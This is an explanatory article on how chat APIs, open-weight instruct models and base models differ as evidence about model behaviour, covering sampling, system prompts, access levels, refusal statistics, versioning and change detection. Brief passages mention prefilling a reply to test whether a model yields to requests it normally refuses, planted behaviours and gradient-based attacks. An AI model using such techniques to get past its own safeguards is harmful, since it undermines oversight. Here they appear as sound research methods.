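# Chat APIs, open-weight instruct models and base models: what each level of access lets researchers learn about model behaviour

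## Base models, instruct models and chat APIs

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude contain at least one language model, usually along with much other software. Researchers run experiments on these models to measure their factual knowledge and biases, and to learn when they refuse requests and how they produce answers. How much an experiment can show depends on the researcher's access to the model. Many researchers see only the text that a company's chat service returns. Others have the model itself, a very large file of numbers, on their own computers, and can read its probabilities, record its internal computations or train it further.

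A *base model* is a language model that has completed only its first and longest phase of training, on ordinary text. It continues whatever text it gets. An *instruct model* is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer in dialogue. A *chat API* (application programming interface) lets programs send messages to a company's hosted model and receive replies. Asking each one "What is the capital of France?" shows how they differ.

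### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and predicts *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages are split more often. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

Each token becomes a list of numbers, and these lists pass through the many layers of a neural network. The numbers that training has fixed in the network are its *weights*. The numbers that the network computes along the way, for one particular text, are its *activations*. At the end comes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

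pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is a setting called the *temperature*. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens that might follow "So long and thanks for":

| Token | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
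|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Temperature is a setting chosen when running the model, and changing it does not change the logits. It can hide how strongly a model prefers a word. A researcher who saw "all" in 95 of 100 responses could not tell whether the model strongly prefers the word or gives it a probability of 44% and was run at a temperature of 0.1.

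After the network computes the probabilities, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the model produces a special token that marks the end. Always picking the most probable token (*greedy decoding*) produces generic, repetitive prose. Picking at random according to the probabilities (*sampling*) produces too many odd tokens, because the unlikely tokens together make up a sizeable share of the total probability. The software therefore usually sharpens the distribution with a lower temperature, or removes the least likely tokens, before sampling.

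A reply is therefore one draw from many possible replies. To find the probabilities behind it, a researcher must either send the same prompt many times and count the replies, or get the probabilities directly. These are usually given as *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities, so 0.44 becomes about −0.82. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. The program that uses a model's weights to compute these probabilities and generate replies is called an *inference engine*.

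### The base model continues the question

The weights of a base model come from *pretraining*. The developer collects an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. For a sequence with T predictions the network incurs an average penalty, or loss, of

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁ … wₜ)

The loss is small when the network gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights that the developer saves at some point in training.

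Pretraining trains a model only to predict what comes next in a text. On the web, "What is the capital of France?" may be followed by its answer or by another quiz question, so a base model could reasonably continue with "Paris" or with "What is the capital of Germany?" Jurafsky and Martin reproduce some early outputs of this kind from OpenAI's GPT. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. It responded to a request to translate "The small dog" into French by writing that the small dog crossed the road.

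A base model that produces such outputs may still have the fact or the skill. If the researcher writes "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, the text looks like a page of questions and answers, and the right answer becomes a likely continuation. A few worked examples at the top of the prompt also help. They can help even when their answers are wrong, which Jurafsky and Martin take as a sign that examples mainly convey the task and the format.

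### The instruct model reads it inside a template

*Post-training* is all the training a developer applies after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. Instruction tuning continues to train the model to predict tokens, now on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses, and computes the loss only on the response. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better, and makes the better one more probable. The preferred response can still be false. In one published pair about whether ketchup is a smoothie, it claims that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, which rewards the model for correct answers. Developers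 use it especially for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

All this changes the model's weights but not its basic operation. Hugging Face, whose website distributes many downloadable models, stresses in its guide *Chat templates* that a chat-trained model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The *chat template*, a set of special markers, makes the sequence look like a conversation by dividing it into system, user and assistant turns. For the question about France, the model would typically read a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The most likely continuation is then an answer. Without that last marker, the model may carry on writing the user's message.

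The markers differ between models, even those built on the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are both built on Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B-Instruct's format puts marks around each user message, while Zephyr-7B's labels each speaker. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes such models perform drastically worse, which complicates any test that compares models. People who run the weights themselves have full control of the template. They can drop it, or write the first words of the assistant's answer and let the model continue.

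### The chat service puts more around it

A company's chat service surrounds an instruct model with further software. The provider usually puts a *system prompt* before the conversation, a set of instructions that it may not show to the user. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model reads an instruction to be a helpful and knowledgeable assistant and to answer concisely and correctly, followed by the question about France. Real system prompts are longer. The one for Claude Opus 4 had 1,700 words, including rules about weapons and the length of bullet points. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, judge that the overwhelming majority of closed chat interfaces have a hidden and undocumented system prompt, and name Claude as one of the few whose provider publishes at least part of it.

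They also list other things that may sit between the user and the model: input and output filters, web search, knowledge bases, adaptation to the individual user, and hidden reasoning. Any of these could affect the answer even to a question about France. With web search, the model writes a search command, a program runs it and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there, so "Paris" may come from a page the program just fetched. With hidden reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps that the user never sees. Providers also generally don't state how they pick tokens from the distribution.

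Sometimes a different model answers from the one the user selected. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. If they flag a request that concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 replies instead and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but at launch it happened with most requests about biology and chemistry. A researcher who compared Fable's answers on geography and biology without reading the notices would often have been comparing Fable with Opus. According to an Anthropic help page, the classifiers also check files, stored memories and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch.

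Anthropic offers the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted, to selected organisations as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an upgrade that follows the same pattern. The two products share one set of weights but behave differently by design. In research papers, "model" can mean the weights or the entire hosted system. Someone who sees only the replies cannot separate the effects of the weights from those of the rest of the system, which puts many inferences from chat services in doubt.

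In hosted systems, an *endpoint* is a callable model service that a program addresses by provider and model name. A *snapshot* is a fixed, dated version of a hosted model. OpenAI's GPT-4o had three, from May, August and November 2024.

### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) classified access by what it lets an outside auditor do. They took the black-box, grey-box and white-box categories from software testing and added two of their own.

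- *Black-box access*: the auditor designs inputs, sends them to the system and analyses the outputs.
- *Grey-box access*: the auditor also gets a limited view of the inside, for example the probabilities from which the system samples, or some activations.
- *White-box access*: the auditor has the whole model, including weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small change in a weight or an input would change the result), and can *fine-tune* it, meaning train it further.
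- *De facto white-box access*: the auditor can run any procedure on the model indirectly, through an arrangement that prevents copying of the weights. Casper and colleagues class this as a very light shade of grey.
- *Outside-the-box access*: the auditor gets information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

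Casper and colleagues then match techniques to these categories. With queries alone, researchers can run test sets and search for failures by hand or by automated trial and error. Sampling probabilities help guide that search. Gradient-based attacks, the study of internal mechanisms and fine-tuning all require white-box access or de facto white-box access, which allows everything on the paper's list except copying the weights. Researchers can also use fine-tuning to test detection methods, by training a known habit into a model (a *planted behaviour*) and scoring each method on whether it finds the habit.

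Outside-the-box access, such as access to training records, is a different kind of access from being able to query a model or inspect its weights. Training records alone do not let researchers query the model, and the weights do not include a list of the texts the model was trained on.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, have more confidence in queries. They regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit and accept that it often needs a supplement, such as log-probabilities, but they consider full access to the training pipeline unnecessary in many cases. They argue in part that an auditor can definitively attribute the evidence from queries to the system that produced it. This is true of the system as a whole but not of the language model inside it. The disagreement with Casper and colleagues is therefore smaller than the titles suggest,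 and much of it depends on what one wants to know. Queries can do much to establish whether a hiring tool recommends men more often than women, because that is a question about outputs, but they will not show whether the preference came from pretraining, post-training or a line in the system prompt.

### Open weights, full openness and the stage of training

A *closed model* is one whose weights the developer does not release, so outsiders can use it only through the developer's or a partner's service. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Michaelov and colleagues use the term only if the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture and enough code to compute the complete probability distribution for any input are also available.

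Neither definition requires the developer to reveal the training data. A *fully open model* comes with its data, its training code and usually its intermediate checkpoints; Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM are examples. In Casper and colleagues' terms, it combines white-box access with much of outside-the-box access. When an open-weight model names the capital of France, its user can read the exact probability of "Paris" and look for the activations that produce it, but may have no way to check whether the training text included that question and its answer. This matters much more when the questions come from a medical examination, because of *contamination*, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. The model may then answer from memory questions that were meant to test reasoning.

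Researchers who can download a model may also lack the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B Instruct needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, even with its weights stored at reduced precision, at a cost of about $200,000 excluding servers. At the original precision and with the longest inputs the model accepts, the number rises to twelve. Small models can run on a personal computer, but many researchers use large ones through another organisation's endpoint and see only what it returns. Some endpoints return text, and others add log-probabilities. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a resource for researchers in the United States, gives access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

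Access and stage of training therefore vary independently. The original GPT-3 was a base model, but outsiders could reach it only through OpenAI's API. Michaelov and colleagues cite it as a hosted language model without the surrounding components of a modern chat service. It also offered token probabilities before OpenAI withdrew it. Mistral-7B-Instruct, by contrast, is an assistant that anyone can download. Access and stage of training are easy to confuse because the best-known closed models are chat assistants and people tend to encounter base models as downloads.

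Researchers who compare a closed chat service with a downloaded base model cannot tell whether a difference comes from the training stage, the underlying model or the surrounding software, because all three vary at once. They can come much closer to isolating the effect of post-training by running Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct on the same machine with the same settings, although they still have to account for the chat template.

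| Object | Example | Obtainable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Closed instruct model in a chat app | ChatGPT in a browser | Replies of the whole system, under the provider's settings |
| Closed instruct model through a chat API | GPT-4o | Replies in large numbers, often with some control over sampling; log-probabilities from some providers |
| Hosted base model | The original GPT-3 (withdrawn) | Continuations of any text; token probabilities |
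| Open-weight model on another organisation's endpoint | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Text; on some endpoints also log-probabilities or activations |
| Downloaded instruct model | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Complete next-token probabilities, activations, gradients, results of retraining, behaviour with any template or none |
| Downloaded base model and its instruct version | Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct | The same for both, and so the differences that post-training made |
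| Fully open model | Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM | The same for each released version, along with searches of the training data and comparisons between checkpoints |

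## What text from a chat API can and cannot show

A researcher who sends questions to a closed model gets text back, and can count the replies, grade them and compare them with another model's. Michaelov and colleagues ask whether such text can support research whose results should hold beyond the run that produced them, whether for the same model next month or for language models in general. They divide this research into three kinds by goal. *Model evaluation* tests what a model does with given inputs, even when there is no right answer. *Model comparison* evaluates two or more models and looks for differences. *Model interpretability* looks for the causes of behaviour in the training data, the architecture or the activations. They conclude that closed models in their current state are "generally unsuitable" for all three.

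### The argument

The conclusion rests on three premises, each of which Michaelov and colleagues present as a problem.

*Versioning.* A result from May is evidence about a model's behaviour in December only if the same name still leads to the same system. Providers update their systems and retire old ones, as Google did when it began routing requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A provider could reduce the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping that version available for a reasonable period and giving trustworthy assurances of both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all three.

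A claim about a language model's behaviour is valid only if the model produced that behaviour. A closed service also contains other components, and outsiders cannot see which part produced a given reply.

Some questions about a model can't be answered from the text of its replies alone. Suppose a researcher tests a model's grasp of the physical world with a story in which Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. The researcher would compare the probability the model gives to "leaves", which is unusual but would work, with the probability it gives to "water", which would not. If the API returns only the word "clothes", the researcher can't make that comparison. Text is also hard to grade, because a correct answer can take many forms. Exact matching marks a right answer in unexpected words as wrong, a second model acting as judge makes its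 own errors, and human graders have biases and may lack the expertise for difficult tasks.

Michaelov and colleagues then set out which goals each kind of model can serve:

| Research goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof (showing that some system can do a thing) | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that someone can check | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation | Only in principle, after solving versioning | Yes |
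| Model comparison | Only in principle, after solving versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Interpretability from behaviour | Only in principle, after solving all three problems | Yes |
| Interpretability from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

### Credit assignment and a 30% refusal rate

Careful record-keeping helps less with credit assignment than with the other two problems. Even researchers who record the date and version of every request cannot record the effect of a component they do not know about.

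Michaelov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Schick and colleagues in which a system with a calculator did better at arithmetic than its language model did alone. Someone who saw only the correct answers might have concluded that training on text had taught the model to calculate. Language models also react strongly to small changes in a prompt, so two services built on identical weights could score differently because their hidden system prompts differ.

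Refusals make the difficulty easy to put into numbers. Suppose a researcher sends 100 requests to a service and it refuses 30. The service may have an input filter that stops some requests before the model reads them and returns a message that looks like any other refusal. If the filter blocks a share f of the requests, and the model refuses a share m of those that reach it, the total refusal rate is

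R = f + (1 − f) × m

The researcher knows R, which is 0.30, and has one equation for two unknowns. Every row of this table fits:

| Filter blocks | Model refuses, of the requests that reach it | Total refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 22.2% | 30% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% |

The model is fairly cautious in the top row and answers everything it reads in the bottom row, but its replies are the same in both.

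The 30% is uncertain, because another 100 requests would have given a slightly different count. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 39%. This assumes 100 independent requests. Ten prompts sent ten times each would give less information about requests in general, so the interval would be wider. With 10,000 independent requests the interval would shrink to between 29.1% and 30.9%, but all four rows of the table would still fit, so the larger sample would not solve the credit assignment problem.

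If one chat service refuses 30 of 100 requests and another refuses 20, the difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 6, treating the two samples as independent, so the services might not differ at all. Even if a much larger sample confirms the difference, the second company may have either a more permissive model or a stricter model with a looser filter.

Some providers now label refusals that come from a safety classifier. Anthropic's API marks a request that its classifiers have declined with the stop reason "refusal" and a category such as "bio", according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Researchers can count these separately from replies in which the model declines in its own words. This improves on what Michaelov and colleagues describe, but outside researchers still can't tell how the model would have responded to the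 requests the classifiers stopped. If the classifiers stop 20 of 100 requests and the model refuses 10 of the other 80, the model's own refusal rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 10%, if it would have answered all 20, to 30%, if it would have refused them all. Finding the actual rate requires running the model without the classifiers.

Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for outsiders to separate a closed model's refusals from those of the system around it. The provider could make this possible by hosting the language model by itself, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or by letting customers configure everything around it. With open weights, researchers can run the model alone and measure its refusals directly.

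### What the APIs let a researcher control in late 2026

Chat APIs used to offer several controls that let researchers narrow these uncertainties. The large providers have been withdrawing these controls from their newer models, most of which reason before they answer.

Temperature is the clearest example of a sampling setting that chat API providers now restrict. At first, in *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Google only advised against changing it, because it had optimised the models' reasoning for the default. In July 2026 Google deprecated temperature along with top_p and top_k, two settings that exclude unlikely tokens. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores all three, and Google has announced that later generations will return an error if a request includes them. Anthropic tells developers to omit the same settings for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* allows temperature and top_p only when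 reasoning is switched off, which is possible with smaller models in the family but not with GPT-6 Astra.

| Control | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top_p | Developers must omit them; some values return an error | Unavailable | Ignored |
| Amount of reasoning | Five levels, "high" by default; no off switch | Several levels; no off switch | Levels, "medium" by default |
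| Reasoning text | Summary on request | Summary on request | Summary on request |

Without a temperature setting, researchers can still count how often each reply to a repeated prompt occurs, but they cannot separate the model's probabilities from the effect of the provider's sampling rule. Log-probabilities would help, but OpenAI also removes them whenever reasoning is on.

A *seed* is a number that starts the random-number generator, so the same seed should lead to the same random choices. *OpenAI Chat Completions*, an independent reference for developers, lists the seed among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject. Seeds gave limited assurance anyway. Michaelov and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer fully deterministic output even where they allow some control over sampling. Google suggests writing explicit rules into the system instructions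 to make replies more consistent. This may well work for a business application, but it is a poor substitute in an experiment because it changes the prompt and therefore the behaviour under study.

Developers can still write their own system instructions on all three services, but they have largely lost *prefilling*, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. Prefilling let researchers force an answer into a fixed format, or test whether a model would go along with a request it normally refuses if its reply began with agreement. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Google's models from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards return an error if a request ends with a partly written reply. Both companies recommend using instructions instead, but the model may not follow them.

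Reasoning is now the setting that needs the most attention. A request that does not specify an effort level runs at "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5 and "high" on Fable 5.2, so a study that leaves both at their defaults compares them at different levels of effort. Reasoning also counts towards the maximum length of a reply. If that maximum is low, Fable 5.2 can use all of it on reasoning and return no text, and a script that grades empty replies as wrong will underestimate the model. Researchers can easily compare answers with and without reasoning on Claude Opus 5 at most effort levels, but they cannot do this on Fable 5.2. Anthropic found that even an instruction to answer directly did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort and above.

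Researchers also see little of the model's reasoning. A Japanese edition of Google's documentation, *Gemini が考えています* ("Gemini is thinking"), describes two fields for each step of reasoning, an encrypted representation that is always present and a summary that may be empty. OpenAI also has a summary option, and Anthropic returns readable summaries to developers who ask for them. A summary can show roughly how a model approached a problem. Because summaries leave things out, an omission is only weak evidence that the model did not consider something. Anthropic's classifiers decline a category of requests called "reasoning_extraction", so asking the model to write out its hidden reasoning may produce a refusal.

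Two further rules affect experiments on long conversations. To test whether an early message influenced a later answer, a researcher can change that message and run the rest again. On Fable 5.2 this returns an error if the request includes reasoning that followed the original message. The researcher can have the API discard the reasoning and continue, but then both the message and the reasoning have changed. The other rule ties reasoning to the account that produced it. If a second laboratory replays a stored conversation from its own unlinked account, the API removes the earlier reasoning before passing the conversation to the model. The request still succeeds, so the laboratory may not realise that its model received a different input. Anyone attempting a replication would need to turn on an optional setting that makes the API list what it removed.

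### The consumer app is a different system

Most people use these models through an app or a website, where the company controls most of the model's setup. Researchers using the API write the system instructions, choose the tools and can start every request with an empty history. This control makes the API better than the app for studying the model itself, though the app is better for studying what users see.

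A question refused through an API may still be answered in a chat service. Claude Fable 5 launched with an automatic switch to Claude Opus 4.8 for flagged requests, but developers who use Fable 5.2 through the API have to request such a fallback or build their own. Without one, a flagged biology question counts as a refusal, while a user whose service switches models may get a good answer from the other model. A study of refusals that used the API without a fallback would overstate how often such users go without an answer.

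### What closed models are good for

Michaelov and colleagues accept several uses of closed models, the simplest of which is the existence proof. If a service translates a difficult passage well, then some system can translate that passage, even if researchers don't know how the service works and it later changes. Researchers can also use a closed model's score as a rough upper reference point for judging open models, as long as they remember that the score may change.

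One harmful reply proves that the service can produce such replies, but a hundred harmless replies are much weaker evidence that it cannot. If the true rate of harmful replies were 3%, a sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Even a rate far below 3% could affect many people if the product has hundreds of millions of users.

A solution from a closed model is safe to use if someone can check it. A mathematical proof, for example, is valid or invalid regardless of how it was found. Claims about *how* the model found it need more evidence. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, objects that outsiders cannot search the training data to establish whether a result was new, cannot repeat the work after the model has changed, and often do not get the transcripts that would show how much people helped. These objections weaken the claim that the model reasoned its way to a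 proof unaided, even when the proof is valid.

Researchers who want to know how chatbots affect their users should generally study the chatbots those users have, as earlier researchers did when they studied how people perceive the output of Google Translate. This also applies to research on harm, because bias or misleading text in a widely used product matters even if nobody can say which component caused it. Showing that the problem exists may be enough to justify action.

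### Evaluating the product instead of the model

These exceptions suggest a broader reply to Michaelov and colleagues. If researchers want to study the deployed system itself, its hidden prompt and filters are part of what they are measuring, not a source of error. Suppose a consumer agency wants to know how often a popular chatbot gives wrong advice about tenants' rights. Of the three problems, only versioning would affect its study. The agency does not need to separate the model from the web search, because tenants receive the combined result, and it does not need token probabilities, because tenants see only text.

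Michaelov and colleagues agree with much of this position. Their discussion lists evaluation among the goals threatened by the credit assignment problem, but in their table, evaluation of a closed model depends only on versioning. These are consistent if the table refers to the whole product and the discussion to the language model inside it. They also write that evaluating and comparing closed models "as complete commercial products" could be possible if providers solved versioning, though nobody could then infer why one product did better.

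Even that condition seems too strict for the agency's purpose. An error rate measured in October becomes less informative as the company changes the product, but it was a sound measurement of what tenants were getting at the time, and the agency can repeat the test. Dated snapshots keep the result useful somewhat longer. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the November 2025 snapshot of GPT-5.1 in April 2027, which gives researchers a little under 17 months to repeat a test on that snapshot through the API. "Generally unsuitable" is therefore a fair description of closed models as evidence about language models, but it is too harsh for tests of products.

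Researchers who want to draw conclusions about a product have to study it as people use it. If they send prompts through the API with their own system instructions and then report how a consumer chatbot treats its users, they have tested the wrong system. If they also draw conclusions about language models in general, they face the credit assignment problem, because the text doesn't show what produced the behaviour. For the same reason, even a well-designed test that found a fifth of the answers wrong would not show the company what to repair.

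Some researchers want a stricter rule. In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison recounts an argument by the language researcher Anna Rogers that nobody should have to compare new work with a model that is neither open nor reasonably reproducible. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for major conferences on language technology, now advises reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. In psychology, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (2026), urge researchers to prioritise open models and standardise how they report their methods. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models. None could be reproduced in full, partly because models had been withdrawn and studies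 depended on particular versions.

*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) proposes a compromise in which every study of a proprietary model also includes at least one open model. Other laboratories could then rerun at least part of the work after the closed model is no longer available. But the open model's results would not explain the closed model's behaviour. If the open model refused 10 of the 100 requests and the closed service refused 30, the extra 20 refusals could still have come from the service's filter.

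## Whether one model name means one model

The same model name may refer to different systems at different times, the versioning problem that Michaelov and colleagues describe. Since 2023, several groups have measured how often this happens and how much it changes the results. Open-weight models have a related problem because the software that runs them also affects their answers, even though the weights stay the same after download.

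### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 supplied in March, in replies that averaged 638 characters. Its June replies averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of a bare "[No]". Zou says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to tell whether either model was improving or declining in general, although some headlines declared that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

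In the paper's first version, all 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and added 500 composite numbers. The March GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June GPT-4 called almost every number composite. Narayanan and Kapoor's view was that neither model could tell whether a number was prime, and that only the default guess had changed. The coding test had a similar weakness. It checked whether a reply would run exactly as written, so the June GPT-4 lost marks for adding text around its code.

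The 84.0% comes from the revised paper, in which Chen and colleagues added 500 composites. A model that called every number prime would have scored 50% on this set, so the March GPT-4 was evidently not just doing that. The two results probably differ because the teams tested different kinds of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew numbers at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about four in five composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model can easily recognise most of those and still guess on the rest.

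GPT-4's behaviour changed, which can break software or experiments that depend on it. But the March and June versions were separate snapshots, and OpenAI's API offered both when the researchers ran their tests. They compared two models with different names, and did not show that either snapshot had changed.

A snapshot helps only while the provider keeps it running. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, its model for writing code. *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using it for a limited but unspecified time. At the time, OpenAI maintained dated snapshots of its newer models for only three months, less time than many journals take to review a paper.

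### Silent updates

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a *silent update* as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The change may be to the weights, the system prompt, the classifiers, the search tool or the rules that decide which model handles a request. System prompts are easy to change. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

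Providers also deliberately reassign some names, called *aliases*, to newer versions as they appear. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models over nineteen months, with ten documented releases. Anthropic and Google also state that they reassign their aliases. Even when the provider documents these changes, a researcher who gives only the alias in a paper leaves readers to work out which model it meant at the time.

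For *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) gave four GPT models the same prompts over 18 months. The prompts asked for the band gap of various compounds, a property that governs how well a material conducts electricity. GPT-4's prediction error stayed within 9% of its average, but GPT-4o's deviated by 43%. They traced that jump to an endpoint change on 20 November 2024. OpenAI has a GPT-4o snapshot with that date in its name, so they had probably been calling an alias. The smaller changes in error are harder to interpret, because replies vary somewhat even when the model stays the same.

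To find out what providers disclose, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that run their own APIs on 29 questions about versions, release notes, retirement and safety evaluations. The developers averaged 44.4% of the available points, from 21.6% for Meta to 62.9% for Cohere. Nearly all of them publish a good deal, but very little of it connects a safety evaluation to the model that customers reach:

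| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated names in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of names that users can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot in the API | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to check that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

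None of the seven developers that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

The scores measure disclosure, not how often developers change their models, so a developer with a low score may never have made a silent update. One person did all the scoring, although a co-author then checked the evidence for the scores.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report that accompanies the model, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". It does not state which of the API's dated snapshots, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them. Anthropic comes closest to linking its results to a specific snapshot. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, although some figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic that a given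 reply came from that snapshot, with the same system prompt and classifiers, because the provider supplies the model name in an API response.

Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, one of seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall also scored, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes whenever they do. An evaluator can record the hash and request the same version later. A developer could publish a hash of its closed weights without revealing them, though users would still have to trust the developer to run the weights that match the hash.

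Different hosts can also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, listed it for another 143 days. Cohere's Command R from March 2024 stayed on Bedrock about eleven months longer than on Cohere's API. Researchers can use the later date to repeat a test, but the second host may run different software around the model. Microsoft's Azure, for instance, applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not.

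### Detecting a change from log-probabilities

Users who cannot rely on disclosure can test an endpoint for changes themselves. Some endpoints return log-probabilities, which users can compare by sending the same prompt twice. These rarely match exactly even when nobody has changed anything, so a mismatch alone does not show a change.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In 16-bit arithmetic, 2048 + 1 rounds to 2048, so (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. A server usually processes requests from many users in a batch, and the makeup of the batch can change how it carries out these sums. Successive requests may also go to different processors. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, the log-probability of each possible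 next token fluctuated around an average.

Their method, log-probability tracking, treats these fluctuations as ordinary measurement noise:

1. Send the prompt "x" several times, ask for one token of output each time, and save the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. APIs that offer this return between 5 and 20.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. For each token, average its log-probability over the requests in each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest log-probability on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
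4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

5. Find out how often S would be this large by chance.

Suppose an endpoint returns log-probabilities for just two tokens, "It" and "You", and a researcher sends four requests in each of two weeks. These numbers are invented:

| Request | "It", week 1 | "You", week 1 | "It", week 2 | "You", week 2 |
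|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.05 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.18 | −0.58 | −1.07 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −1.22 | −0.62 | −1.03 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.05 |
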